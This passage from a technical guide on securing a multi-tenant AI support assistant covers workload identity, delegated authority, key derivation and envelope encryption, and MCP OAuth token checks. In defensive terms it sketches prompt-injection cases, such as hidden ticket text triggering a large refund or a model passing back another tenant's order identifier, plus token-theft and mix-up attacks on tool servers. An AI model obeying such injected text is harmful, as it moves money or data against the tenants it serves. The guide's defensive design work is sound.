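5. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, and looks up that process's properties.
6. If they match the registration entry, the helper gives the runtime the certificate for "furniture-shop/email" and the private key that goes with it.

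The runtime can now present the certificate to the customer-records store and prove that it holds the matching private key. The store can prove its own identity in the same way. If the certificate lasts an hour, the helper gets a new one before it expires. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key has at most an hour to use them, whereas the customer-records key in the company's inventory works until someone cancels it. Outside services, such as the payment service, may accept only their own tokens, in which case the runtime can use its certificate to identify itself to the system that issues or stores those tokens.

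SPIRE can only separate programs that differ in some property it can check. If one process serves all 50 tenants, the helper cannot detect which tenant the process is working for, so it gives the process the same identity for all of them. To give each tenant its own identity, the company could run 50 processes, each as a different operating-system user. It would need 150 processes to separate the channels as well.

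Where those processes run also matters, because the server sends each helper only the entries for its own machine. If the company spreads its 50 tenants evenly over five machines, an attacker who takes complete control of one can get the identities of ten tenants. The SPIRE server needs much stronger protection, because whoever controls it can issue any identity.

A valid certificate shows which program made a request, but not why, so it does not stop prompt injection.

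The model's name is a poor identity for an agent because the same model runs in every session. A permission granted to the name would apply to all 50 tenants, and their log entries would look alike. Other companies may use the same model too. The name would also change whenever the company upgraded its model, even if the assistant's job stayed the same. Asking the model to identify itself is no better, since an attacker can write the same words.

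The identity should belong to the environment in which an agent runs, along with the agent's storage, network access and permissions. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital-identity company, recommended this in its comments to NIST. The model's name and version are still worth recording in the log, because copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses.

### Acting as itself or for a user

An agent with its own identity may still use someone else's authority. Microsoft finds that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may then show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

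The support assistant should use its own identity when no user is involved. If it closes old tickets every night, it needs its own permission to do so. It should also use its own identity when the person asking doesn't have the necessary authority to delegate. The customer with the broken lamp can request a refund, but she has no right to move money out of the shop's account. The shop has given the assistant that right, and her identity determines only which orders the assistant may refund.

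When a user asks for something she is allowed to do herself, the assistant should act for her. The shop's staff use Slack to request refunds for customers. Suppose a trainee may refund up to £20 and the manager up to £1,000, while the assistant has a limit of £100. The largest refund each can obtain depends on whose permissions the payment service checks:

| Who asks | Assistant's permissions only | User's permissions only | Both |
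|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | £100 | £20 | £20 |
| Manager | £100 | £1,000 | £100 |

If the service checks only the assistant's permissions, the trainee can refund five times as much as the shop allows her, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. If it checks only the user's permissions, hidden text in a ticket that the manager asks about could lead to a refund of £1,000. If it checks both, the lower limit applies. The manager can still make a larger refund, but she has to do it herself in the payment service.

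The request should also name the user and the assistant. If it named only the manager, the log would show that she had made the refund, even if she had never requested it. For this reason, NIST criticises the common practice of running agents under a user's own account.

An agent can keep the same identity from task to task. Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its permissions. For example, the name "furniture-shop/email" could stay the same for years while its certificates last an hour each, and the log could include a session number for each action. Microsoft also advises giving each agent a named owner and a written purpose.

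### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working out how organisations should put these ideas into practice. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for a possible project and invited comments until 2 April. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should be permanent or change with the task. They also asked how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. They proposed building on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE.

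The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE has since published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now US federal agencies' term for AI.) Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, discussed the feedback at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or make more radical changes, but more of them favoured adapting the standards.

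In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST concluded that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. Under these principles, an agent's identity should be distinct from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten.

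The concept paper focused on agents that organisations run themselves and left outside agents for later, but NCCoE has since decided to look at consumer uses too. These are harder because a business has no control over the identity of a customer's own agent. If a customer has given her AI agent her password and it writes to the furniture shop about her lamp, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from her. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at separate credentials for such agents, but the work is at an early stage. For now, the shop can apply the same limits to every message from her account, whether she or her agent wrote it.

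## Derive separate keys for tenants, channels and purposes

The support company has 150 connectors, one for each pair of tenant and channel. Each pair needs separate keys for signing messages to the runtime, encrypting stored conversations and signing refund records, so the company needs 450 keys. A key hierarchy lets it guard a few keys very well and use them to produce or encrypt the rest.

### The company's key hierarchy

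If the furniture shop is tenant 17, its keys fit into the hierarchy like this:

| Level | Number of keys | Example | Keys below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | The company's root key | 650 |
| Tenant | 50 | Tenant 17 | 12 |
| Channel | 150 | Tenant 17, email | 3 |
| Purpose | 450 | Tenant 17, email, verify | 0 |

The root key stays in a hardware security module, a device that computes with a key without releasing it. That makes the root key hard to steal, but a program with permission to use the module could still request every tenant's keys. The company can prevent this by putting a small key service in front of the module. The service checks the caller's certificate and gives the program named "furniture-shop/email" only the email key for tenant 17.

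The runtime derives three keys from the email key. The verification key is the secret the shop's connector uses to compute a code for each message. The encryption key encrypts other keys, including those that protect stored conversations. The signing key signs a record of each refund that a customer requested by email.

Signing requires a different kind of key. The connector and the runtime hold the same verification key, so either can produce a valid code. If the shop had such a key to check its refund records, it could also forge them. Digital signatures avoid this because the shop checks them with a public key, which cannot be used to sign. The company generates each key pair at random and keeps the private key encrypted under the channel's encryption key.

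### One purpose and a limited period for each key

NIST's key-management guidelines, last revised in May 2020, give three reasons for using a key for only one purpose. One is that using the same key in two different processes can weaken one or both of them. Another is that separate keys limit the damage from a leak. If the connector's verification key also protected stored conversations, a technician who saw it in the connector's settings could read the shop's old emails with customers.

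Third, different uses can require an operator to keep a key for different lengths of time. The operator should destroy a private signing key when its period of use ends, so that nobody can steal it later and forge old records. But it needs a decryption key for as long as it wants to read the data. If one private key did both jobs, the operator would have to break one of these rules. NIST allows one key where a single process provides two services, as in authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals whether anyone has changed it.

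NIST also suggests how long to use each key:

| Key | Use it for new data | Keep it for existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Key that derives other keys | About 1 year | Not applicable |
| Message verification | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 more years |
| Encryption of other keys | Up to 2 years, or about a week if it encrypts very many | Up to 3 more years |
| Signing | 1 to 3 years | Destroy the private key and keep the public key for several years |

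Using each key for a shorter period gives attackers less time to reach it and less data to read if they succeed. It also limits how long the company depends on one algorithm. But NIST warns that changing keys frequently can increase the risk of a leak when people distribute them by hand. It calls its suggested periods rough guidelines.

NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) bases these periods more on the risk that someone will get access to a key than on the strength of the algorithm. For stored data, the draft replaces fixed periods with limits on how much one key encrypts, such as a single file. The support company can follow this by giving each stored conversation its own key. The draft was open for comment until February 2026, but the 2020 edition is still in force, and Encryption Consulting, a security firm, recommends following that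 edition.

### How to derive a key

Key derivation usually relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a fixed-length string. With the hash function SHA-256, the result is 32 bytes long. The same key and message always give the same result, but someone without the key cannot predict it.

Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, describe a method with two steps. The first, called extract, turns an uneven source of randomness into a good key. The second, called expand, produces as many further keys as a program needs:

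```
Extract:  K = HMAC(salt, input secret)

Expand:   T(1) = HMAC(K, info | 0x01)
          T(2) = HMAC(K, T(1) | info | 0x02)
          T(3) = HMAC(K, T(2) | info | 0x03)
```

The vertical bar joins two strings, and 0x01 is a one-byte block counter. The salt is a random value that doesn't have to be secret. The "info" is a label for the new key. A program joins up to 255 blocks and takes as many bytes as it needs from the start.

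The company's root key is already random, so it can skip the extract step. It also needs only one block for each key, since its keys are 32 bytes long. To derive the verification key for the furniture shop's email connector, it therefore uses HMAC three times:

```
tenant key       = HMAC(root key,   "tenant 17, version 1" | 0x01)
email key        = HMAC(tenant key, "tenant 17, email, version 1" | 0x01)
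verification key = HMAC(email key,  "tenant 17, email, verify, version 3" | 0x01)
```

The company installs the verification key in the connector. The runtime doesn't need to store a copy. When a message arrives marked "version 3", the runtime repeats the last line and uses the result to check the message's code.

Changing the label or the salt gives an unrelated key. Two of Krawczyk and Eronen's published test cases start from the same secret, but the one with a salt and a label produces a result beginning 3cb25f25, while the one with neither produces a result beginning 8da4e775.

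A password would make a poor root key. As Krawczyk and Eronen explain, the extract step can concentrate randomness but cannot add any, so an attacker could guess likely passwords and derive the keys from each guess.

Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, sets out NIST's own methods. The simplest uses a counter:

```
K(i) = PRF(parent key, i | Label | 0x00 | Context | L)
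```

A pseudorandom function (PRF), such as HMAC, gives results that look random to anyone without the key. For the connector's key, the label would be "verify", the context "tenant 17, email, version 3" and the length L 256 bits. The counter i comes first here and last in HKDF, so the two methods give different keys from the same parent. The company can use either, as long as all its programs use the same one.

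Chen recommends HMAC or a newer function, KMAC, over CMAC. With CMAC, someone who knows the parent key and can choose enough of the input may be able to force a derived key to a particular value. Krawczyk and Eronen criticised an earlier edition of NIST's method because it had no extract step, but a company whose root key is random doesn't need one.

### What a leaked key reveals

Suppose a technician at the furniture shop copies the verification key from the email connector. He can probably work out its label, which isn't secret. But nobody has published a practical shortcut for finding the email key it was derived from, so he would have to try 32-byte keys until one gave the right result, and there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷.

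He can't work out the shop's email encryption key either. It is derived from the same email key with a different label, and knowing HMAC's output for one label doesn't help him predict its output for another.

A leak higher up is much worse, because the thief can run the same calculation as the company. With the shop's email key, they can immediately derive that channel's verification and encryption keys. If they also have a copy of the database, they can decrypt the private signing key. A leaked tenant key exposes all three of the shop's channels, and a leaked root key exposes all 50 tenants.

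The level of the leaked key also determines what the company has to replace. If only the verification key leaked, the company can move the connector to version 4. If the email key leaked, the thief can derive version 4 too, so the company has to replace the email key and every key derived from it.

### Labels that collide

Two keys that are meant to be different can turn out the same if their labels are ambiguous. Suppose a programmer derives the verification keys directly from the root key and builds each label by joining the tenant number, version number, channel and purpose without separators. Tenant 1 with version 12 and tenant 11 with version 2 then both get the label "112emailverify", and therefore the same key.

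The parent and label are the same, so the derived key is too. Tenant 11's connector could therefore submit messages as tenant 1, which is the shared-secret mistake from BodySnatcher on a smaller scale. Deriving a tenant key first would have prevented this collision, but the same mistake could still make two keys within one tenant identical.

NIST requires programmers to define the length and order of the fields unambiguously. The company can do this by writing the length of each field before it. The label for tenant 17's email verification key, version 3, would be "2:17 5:email 6:verify 1:3". A separator such as a slash also works, but only if no field can contain one, so tenant numbers are safer than names that tenants choose.

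### Random keys and envelope encryption

Derived keys cause a problem when a tenant leaves. Suppose the furniture shop cancels its contract and asks the company to delete its conversations, including the copies in old backups. Destroying the key that protects them would normally be the quickest way to make every copy unreadable, but anyone who can use the root key could derive the destroyed key again.

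The alternative is to generate keys at random and store them in encrypted form. This is called envelope encryption. To store one of the shop's email conversations, the runtime:

1. generates a random data key
2. encrypts the conversation with the data key
3. encrypts the data key with the shop's email encryption key
4. stores both encrypted items together and erases the plain data key

To read the conversation, the runtime decrypts the data key and then uses it to decrypt the text. The two approaches compare as follows:

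| | Derived keys | Random keys under envelope encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The root key and the labels | An encrypted copy of every key, with backups |
| Cost of use | One short calculation | A database lookup and a decryption |
| Losing a stored copy | The company can derive the key again | The company loses the data, unless it has a backup |
| Revoking one key | Raise the version number and refuse the old one | Generate a new key and delete the old one |
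| Replacing the key above | Every key below it changes | The keys below stay the same, but the company encrypts them again |
| Deleting data by destroying its key | Impossible while the parent exists | Possible once every copy of the key is gone |

Storage space is hardly a concern, since 450 encrypted keys would take up about 27 kilobytes. Cloud key services usually charge by the key and by the request, so cost can be a concern if the company stores each key there separately. Both approaches avoid most of that cost by keeping only the root key in the service.

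The company can get most of the benefits of both by changing one level of its hierarchy. It generates the 50 tenant keys at random and encrypts them with the root key, then derives the channel keys and most of the purpose keys as before. When the furniture shop leaves, the company destroys one tenant key, which also makes the 12 keys below it unrecoverable. Apart from the data keys, which it stores with the conversations, it has only 200 encrypted keys to back up: the 50 tenant keys and the 150 private signing keys.

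This arrangement also makes planned replacements less work. To replace the root key, the company re-encrypts the 50 tenant keys, which total 1,600 bytes. If it had derived the tenant keys from the root key, replacing the root would change 500 keys, all those below it except the 150 signing keys. Giving each conversation its own data key has a similar advantage. Suppose the shop has stored 20,000 email conversations of 50 kilobytes each. To replace the email encryption key, the company has to re-encrypt 640 kilobytes of data keys instead of a gigabyte of text. But if a thief already has the old encryption key and the encrypted data keys, the company also needs new data keys.

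Destroying a key works only if no copy remains. If the company keeps backups of its encrypted tenant keys for 30 days, it can still recover the shop's conversations for 30 days after destroying the key. NIST also warns that ordinary deletion may leave traces of a key on a disk or in memory. The company also has to delete the shop's data separately from the ticket system and from any log that it didn't encrypt with the shop's keys.

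*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Composio, the company whose breach Material compared with Vercel's. Composio connects AI agents to outside services and stores the tokens they need. It gives each customer project its own key and encrypts those keys with a master key held in AWS's key service. Composio advises customers that serve other businesses, as the support company does, to create a separate project for each business. A customer can also keep the master key in its own cloud account, which lets it make all its stored tokens unreadable without waiting for Composio.

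### Tie each encrypted item to its tenant

Encrypting a token hides it but doesn't necessarily tie it to its tenant. If the company had encrypted every tenant's mailbox token with the same key, an attacker who could edit the database but had no keys could copy the furniture shop's encrypted token into the row for tenant 23. The runtime would decrypt it without an error and open the shop's mailbox while working for tenant 23.

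Authenticated encryption can prevent this. AES-GCM, a common form of it, produces a short code called a tag along with the encrypted data. The program can also supply some context, which AES-GCM does not encrypt but includes when it calculates the tag. In this case:

1. The runtime encrypts the shop's token with the context "tenant 17, email, mailbox token".
2. The attacker copies the encrypted token and its tag into tenant 23's row.
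3. The runtime, working for tenant 23, tries to decrypt the token with the context "tenant 23, email, mailbox token".
4. The tag doesn't match, so AES-GCM returns an error and no token.

The runtime has to take the tenant number from the session it has verified. If it took the number from the database row, the attacker could copy that too, and the tag would match.

If each tenant had a separate encryption key, the copied token would fail to decrypt even without context. The company still needs context wherever one key protects several items. For example, the root key encrypts all 50 tenant keys, and the shop's email encryption key encrypts conversations with thousands of customers. Adding the conversation number to the context prevents an attacker from swapping one customer's conversation for another's. NIST recommends encrypting keys in a way that reveals changes to a key or to the information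 stored with it. If an attacker can break the link between a key and its owner, the company no longer knows whose key it is using.

### Tokens that outside services issue

The company can derive only the keys it creates. The shop's mail provider chooses the mailbox token and the payment service chooses the payment key, so the company can only encrypt them. It should encrypt the mailbox token with the shop's email encryption key. The payment key serves all three channels, so the company should encrypt it with a separate key derived directly from the shop's tenant key.

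Encrypting a credential does not narrow what it permits. The company's customer-records key opens the records of all 50 tenants. If the company encrypted a copy of it under each tenant's key, a thief who decrypted any one copy could still read every tenant's records. To prevent this, the records store must issue narrower credentials.

The runtime also has to decrypt a credential to use it, so encryption doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the runtime. At Vercel, the intruder read customers' variables through an account that had permission to decrypt them.

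Making the stored copy of a token unreadable doesn't cancel the token. O'Leary explains that when a customer deletes a connected account, Composio stops using the account's token but by default doesn't ask the outside service to revoke it. The customer has to select revocation, and some services don't support it.

### Name the algorithm in every key record

Even well-separated keys depend on algorithms that someone may break. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, public-key algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.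 Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

US agencies had already responded to the discoveries that week. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on and make sure they can replace it, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised to publish a faster timetable for retiring older public-key algorithms, but gave no new dates.

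The support company can't determine from these statements which of its algorithms are affected, if any. It can find out where it uses each kind:

| Use | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving keys and verifying messages | Symmetric | HMAC with SHA-256 |
| Encrypting conversations, tokens and other keys | Symmetric | AES-256-GCM |
| Sending a secret to another company's server | Public-key encryption or key exchange | RSA, or the post-quantum standard ML-KEM |
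| Signing refund records and certificates | Public-key signature | RSA, or the post-quantum standard ML-DSA |

The derivation of the shop's verification key uses only symmetric methods, in which both sides use the same secret key. But if the shop runs the email connector on its own server, the company has to send the verification key there. It could encrypt that key with the connector's public key so that only the connector's private key can decrypt it. A weakness in this public-key wrapping could expose the verification key even if HMAC remained secure.

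Under a road map it completed in October 2026, NIST will discourage quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. It will keep approved symmetric methods that offer at least 128 bits of security. The company's key derivation would therefore stay the same, but its signatures and connections to tools would need new algorithms.

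The company should still be able to replace its symmetric algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a model had found a new attack on a weakened version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack doesn't affect systems in use, but people are clearly using AI models to study symmetric algorithms too.

The post-quantum standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The joint statement describes this attack as unrelated to the newer findings. A panel of 21 cryptographers judged that it falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the standards, but to build systems whose algorithms they can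 replace quickly.

A record for each key makes this possible. The record for the connector's verification key might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Key | Tenant 17, email, verify |
| Version | 3 |
| Algorithm | HMAC with SHA-256 |
| Derived from | Tenant 17, email, version 1, using HKDF |
| Create new codes | 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| Accept codes | Until 10 minutes after the last day of use |

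To change the algorithm, the company creates version 4 with the new algorithm's name in both the record and the label. It installs version 4 in the connector, and for a short time the runtime accepts versions 3 and 4. Once the connector has switched, the runtime refuses version 3. The runtime must look up the algorithm in its own records, because an attacker could choose a weak one if the runtime trusted the algorithm named in the incoming message.

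Stored data takes longer because the company has to re-encrypt old conversations with the new algorithm and re-sign its old refund records while it can still trust the existing signatures. For new records, it could use two signatures based on different mathematics and require both to be valid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel encourages such combinations.

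A new encryption algorithm cannot protect data that an attacker has already copied. Someone can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until they can decrypt it. An access token that lasts an hour will have expired by then, but a refresh token or API key that nobody has revoked might still work, and a customer's home address might still be correct.

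## Issue a separate access token for each tool

The company can replace its customer-records key, which covers all 50 tenants, with access tokens that each work for only one tenant and one tool and expire within minutes.

MCP includes an OAuth-based procedure for issuing such tokens. Suppose the company puts an MCP server in front of each of its four tools. To refund an order, the runtime calls the refund server, which now holds the furniture shop's payment key and passes the request to the payment service. The company also runs an authorization server, which issues the tokens for all four tool servers. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer, who can turn people away even if their passports are genuine.

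### How the runtime gets a token

The current version of the procedure dates from 28 July 2026. Its changes apply long-established OAuth practices, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, but they matter more when one client deals with many servers. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the furniture shop's manager would connect the email channel to the refund tool like this:

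1. The runtime sends the refund server a request without a token. The server refuses it with error 401. Its reply gives the address of a metadata document and the scope the runtime needs, such as "refunds:create".
2. The runtime fetches the document, which lists the authorization server that the refund server trusts.
3. The runtime fetches the authorization server's own metadata and records that server's name.
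4. The runtime makes up a random secret and sends the manager's browser to the authorization server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scope and a "resource" parameter with the refund server's address.
5. The manager logs in and approves the connection. The authorization server sends her browser back to the runtime with a one-time code and the server's name.
6. The runtime compares this name with the one it recorded, and stops if they differ.
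7. The runtime sends the authorization server the code, the secret and the resource parameter. It receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
8. The runtime repeats its original request with the access token. The refund server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the refund server.

The manager has to do this only once if the runtime gets a refresh token. When the lamp email arrives a month later, the runtime uses the refresh token to get a new access token that lasts ten minutes.

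The secret in step 4 stops someone who intercepts the one-time code from exchanging it for a token. The authorization server already has the secret's hash and issues a token only if it receives the matching secret.

Comparing names in step 6 prevents a mix-up attack. The runtime may also use tools whose makers run their own authorization servers. An attacker who controlled one of those servers could try to make the runtime send him a code that the company's server had issued. The July revision requires clients to compare the names whenever the authorization server sends one, which the previous version only encouraged. A client may still proceed without this check if the authorization server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does.

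The runtime must also identify itself to the authorization server. The company can register the runtime in advance and let it authenticate with its workload certificate. A client that is new to the server can instead give a web address where the server can read the client's description. Model Context Protocol requires a client that receives credentials at registration to store them under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another.

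### The claims in a correct token

The token for the lamp refund might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "sub": "furniture-shop",
  "client_id": "furniture-shop/email",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796479200,
  "exp": 1796479800,
  "jti": "8f3c2a"
}
```

In a real token, the first two values would be full web addresses. The authorization server signs the claims, so the refund server can detect any change to them.

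| Claim | Meaning | How the refund server uses it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer | Accepts only the company's authorization server |
| aud | Audience | Accepts only its own address |
| sub | Whose authority the token carries | Refunds only the furniture shop's orders |
| client_id | Which program requested the token | Applies the £100 limit for email |
| scope | Permitted actions | Refuses anything except a refund |
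| iat, exp | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Refuses the token after ten minutes |
| jti | The token's own number | Writes it in the log |

This token opens just one of the 600 combinations of tenant, channel and tool. The customer-records key opens 150.

The runtime has to send the token with every request. The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so for servers that need to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished order, Model Context Protocol's announcement of the revision suggests giving the model an identifier to pass back later. The server should then check that the order belongs to the tenant named in the token. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to pass back the identifier of another tenant's order.

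### Why a server must refuse tokens meant for another

Suppose the company issues correct tokens but its refund server doesn't check the audience. An attacker who has taken over the ticket server could then do the following:

1. The runtime opens a ticket for the furniture shop and sends the ticket server a valid token.
2. The attacker copies the token.
3. He sends it to the refund server and asks for a refund on an order he placed with the shop.
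4. The refund server finds that the signature is genuine and the token hasn't expired, so it pays.

A scope of "tickets:write" might prevent this, but a general scope such as "write", used on all four servers, wouldn't. The audience check works in both cases because the token's audience is the ticket server. Without that check, the attacker could wait for each of the 50 tenants to open a ticket and then use that tenant's token on every tool, which is nearly as bad as the single account for everything.

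Forwarding a token causes a related problem. Before it pays, the refund server has to look up the lamp order in the customer records. The easiest way would be to forward the runtime's token to the records server, but the records server would then have to accept tokens meant for the refund server. Anyone who stole a refund token could use it to request all the shop's orders directly from the records server, even if the refund server itself looks up only one. The records server's log would also show the runtime as the caller, whether the request came from the runtime, the refund server or the thief.

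Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it and forbids the server from passing a client's token to another service.

*Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* is a design record for an MCP server that connects AI applications to Nextcloud, a file-storage platform. The server had been forwarding its clients' tokens to Nextcloud, and the record sets out a plan to stop this. By default, the new tokens would name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. These tokens would pass the audience check, but a thief who copied one from the MCP server could still use it directly on Nextcloud. The plan's other option, token exchange, avoids this risk.

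### Exchanging a token for the next service

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, define how a program can present one token and receive another. The refund server would send this request to the authorization server and prove its own identity at the same time:

```
request type:    token exchange
subject token:   the token it received from the runtime
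resource:        records-server
scope:           orders:read
```

The authorization server checks the token and decides whether the refund server may read orders. It then issues a new one:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "aud": "records-server",
  "sub": "furniture-shop",
  "client_id": "refund-server",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796479800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-server",
    "act": { "sub": "furniture-shop/email" }
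  }
}
```

The "act" claim names the actor. Here the refund server acts for the furniture shop, and the inner claim records that the request came through the email runtime. The company has its authorization server copy the runtime's name from the first token's client_id. The records server should base its decision on the outer actor and use the inner one only for its log.

The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no "act" claim and the request appears to come from the shop itself. Delegation suits the assistant better because a server can apply both the user's and the assistant's limits. When the trainee asks for a refund in Slack, "sub" can identify her and "act" the assistant, so the refund server can apply both her £20 limit and the assistant's £100 limit.

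The safety of token exchange depends on the authorization server's rules about which servers may exchange which tokens. If any tool server could exchange any token for one at any other server, an attacker who controlled the ticket server could get a token for the refund server. The company should allow only the exchanges its tools need, such as letting the refund server exchange a token for one that gives it "orders:read" access to the records server. Each exchange adds a request, but the refund server can reuse the new token until it expires.

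The payment service is outside the company and has its own authorization server, which probably won't exchange the company's tokens for its own. The refund server then needs a separate credential issued by the payment service, which is why it holds the shop's payment key.

Companies also don't yet agree on how to describe a chain of actors:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to use the "act" claim across different kinds of tokens, and proposes one.
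- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address a related gap. The exchange standard allows actors inside actors but has no common rules for checking that the chain is true.
- Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, warn that a client might combine one person's valid token with an unrelated actor's token, and so obtain a token that overstates what the actor may do.

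All three documents are drafts. The company can set one rule for its own four servers, but it can't assume that an outside service will interpret the claim the same way.

### Bearer and sender-constrained tokens

The tokens described so far are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. A sender-constrained token works only if the sender also proves that it has a private key. There are two common ways to do this.

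With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the runtime creates a key pair and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. For every request, the runtime signs a short proof that contains the time, the request type and the destination address. The tool server checks the signature, then checks that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

With mutual TLS, the runtime and the tool server both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a hash of the runtime's certificate, and the tool server checks that this hash matches the certificate presented on the connection.

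The difference matters most when a thief has only a copy:

| What the thief has | Bearer token | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can use it until it expires | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| A copy of the token and of one proof | Can use it until it expires | Can repeat that type of request to the same address for a short time, unless the server remembers proofs | No proof to copy |
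| The token and the private key | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires |
| Control of the runtime | Can use it | Can use it | Can use it |

Both methods would also have stopped the attacker in the ticket server, even without an audience check. He receives the runtime's token but not its private key. With DPoP he also receives a proof, but the refund server would reject it because it contains the ticket server's address.

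Like the runtime's workload certificate, neither method stops prompt injection.

Signing a DPoP proof takes a fraction of a millisecond, but every client and server has to support DPoP, their clocks have to agree, and a server has to store recent proofs if it is to reject repeated ones. In Parecki and colleagues' draft, an identity provider that ignores the proof can return an unprotected grant without an error, so the client should check that the grant contains the hash of its public key.

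Mutual TLS takes less work for the company's own servers because the runtime already has a certificate from SPIRE. But many companies put a load balancer in front of their servers, and if the encrypted connection ends there, the load balancer has to pass the certificate's details on to the server. A token also stops working when SPIRE replaces the certificate, which happens every hour, but this is a minor inconvenience when tokens last ten minutes.

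The MCP procedure uses bearer tokens and relies mainly on short lifetimes and careful storage to limit theft. For public clients, such as desktop applications that can't keep a secret, it also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse. The support company could reasonably use mutual TLS between its own programs, and short-lived bearer tokens for outside services that support nothing better.

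### What the MCP procedure leaves open

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone or require only a static API key. Few of the open-source servers in the analysis mentioned earlier used OAuth.

The procedure also doesn't cover local servers, which run on the same machine as the client and exchange messages with it directly. Under the specification, they should take their credentials from the environment, which is where the coding assistant in the NordLayer case found further passwords. An operator can limit the harm by starting each local server as a separate process under its own operating-system user, with only that server's credential in its environment.

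Even a remote server may receive tokens with the wrong audience. Clients must always send the resource parameter, but some authorization servers ignore it. Zuplo, which sells API management software, explains that the token may then name the authorization server itself or a different API as its audience. A correct tool server refuses such a token, and the connection fails. Developers should fix this by changing the authorization server's settings so that it names the right audience. They may be tempted to turn off the audience check instead, which would allow the ticket-server attack again.

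Scopes can also be too coarse. "refunds:create" permits refunds but can't specify the lamp order or a maximum of £40. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds a claim with structured details:

```
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "refund", "order": "4471",
    "max_amount": "40.00", "currency": "GBP" }
]
```

Parecki and colleagues' draft supports this claim. The core MCP procedure describes permissions only as scopes, so the company would have to program its authorization server and its refund server to interpret these fields. Until it does, the refund server has to enforce the £100 limit itself.

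Some servers may not divide permissions at all. On the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor gave users no way to approve an extra scope during a session. The person who replied had trouble finding a server to test this on, because all the MCP servers they used granted the full permissions of the user's account. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that the company should check each tool's scopes before relying on them.

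Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists other matters that the July changes leave to operators, including agent identity, delegation and audit. Tigera sells security software and so has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but they do exist. The specification covers how a client gets a token and how a server checks it, but barely addresses whether the agent should be making a particular request.

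### Why permissions grow during a session

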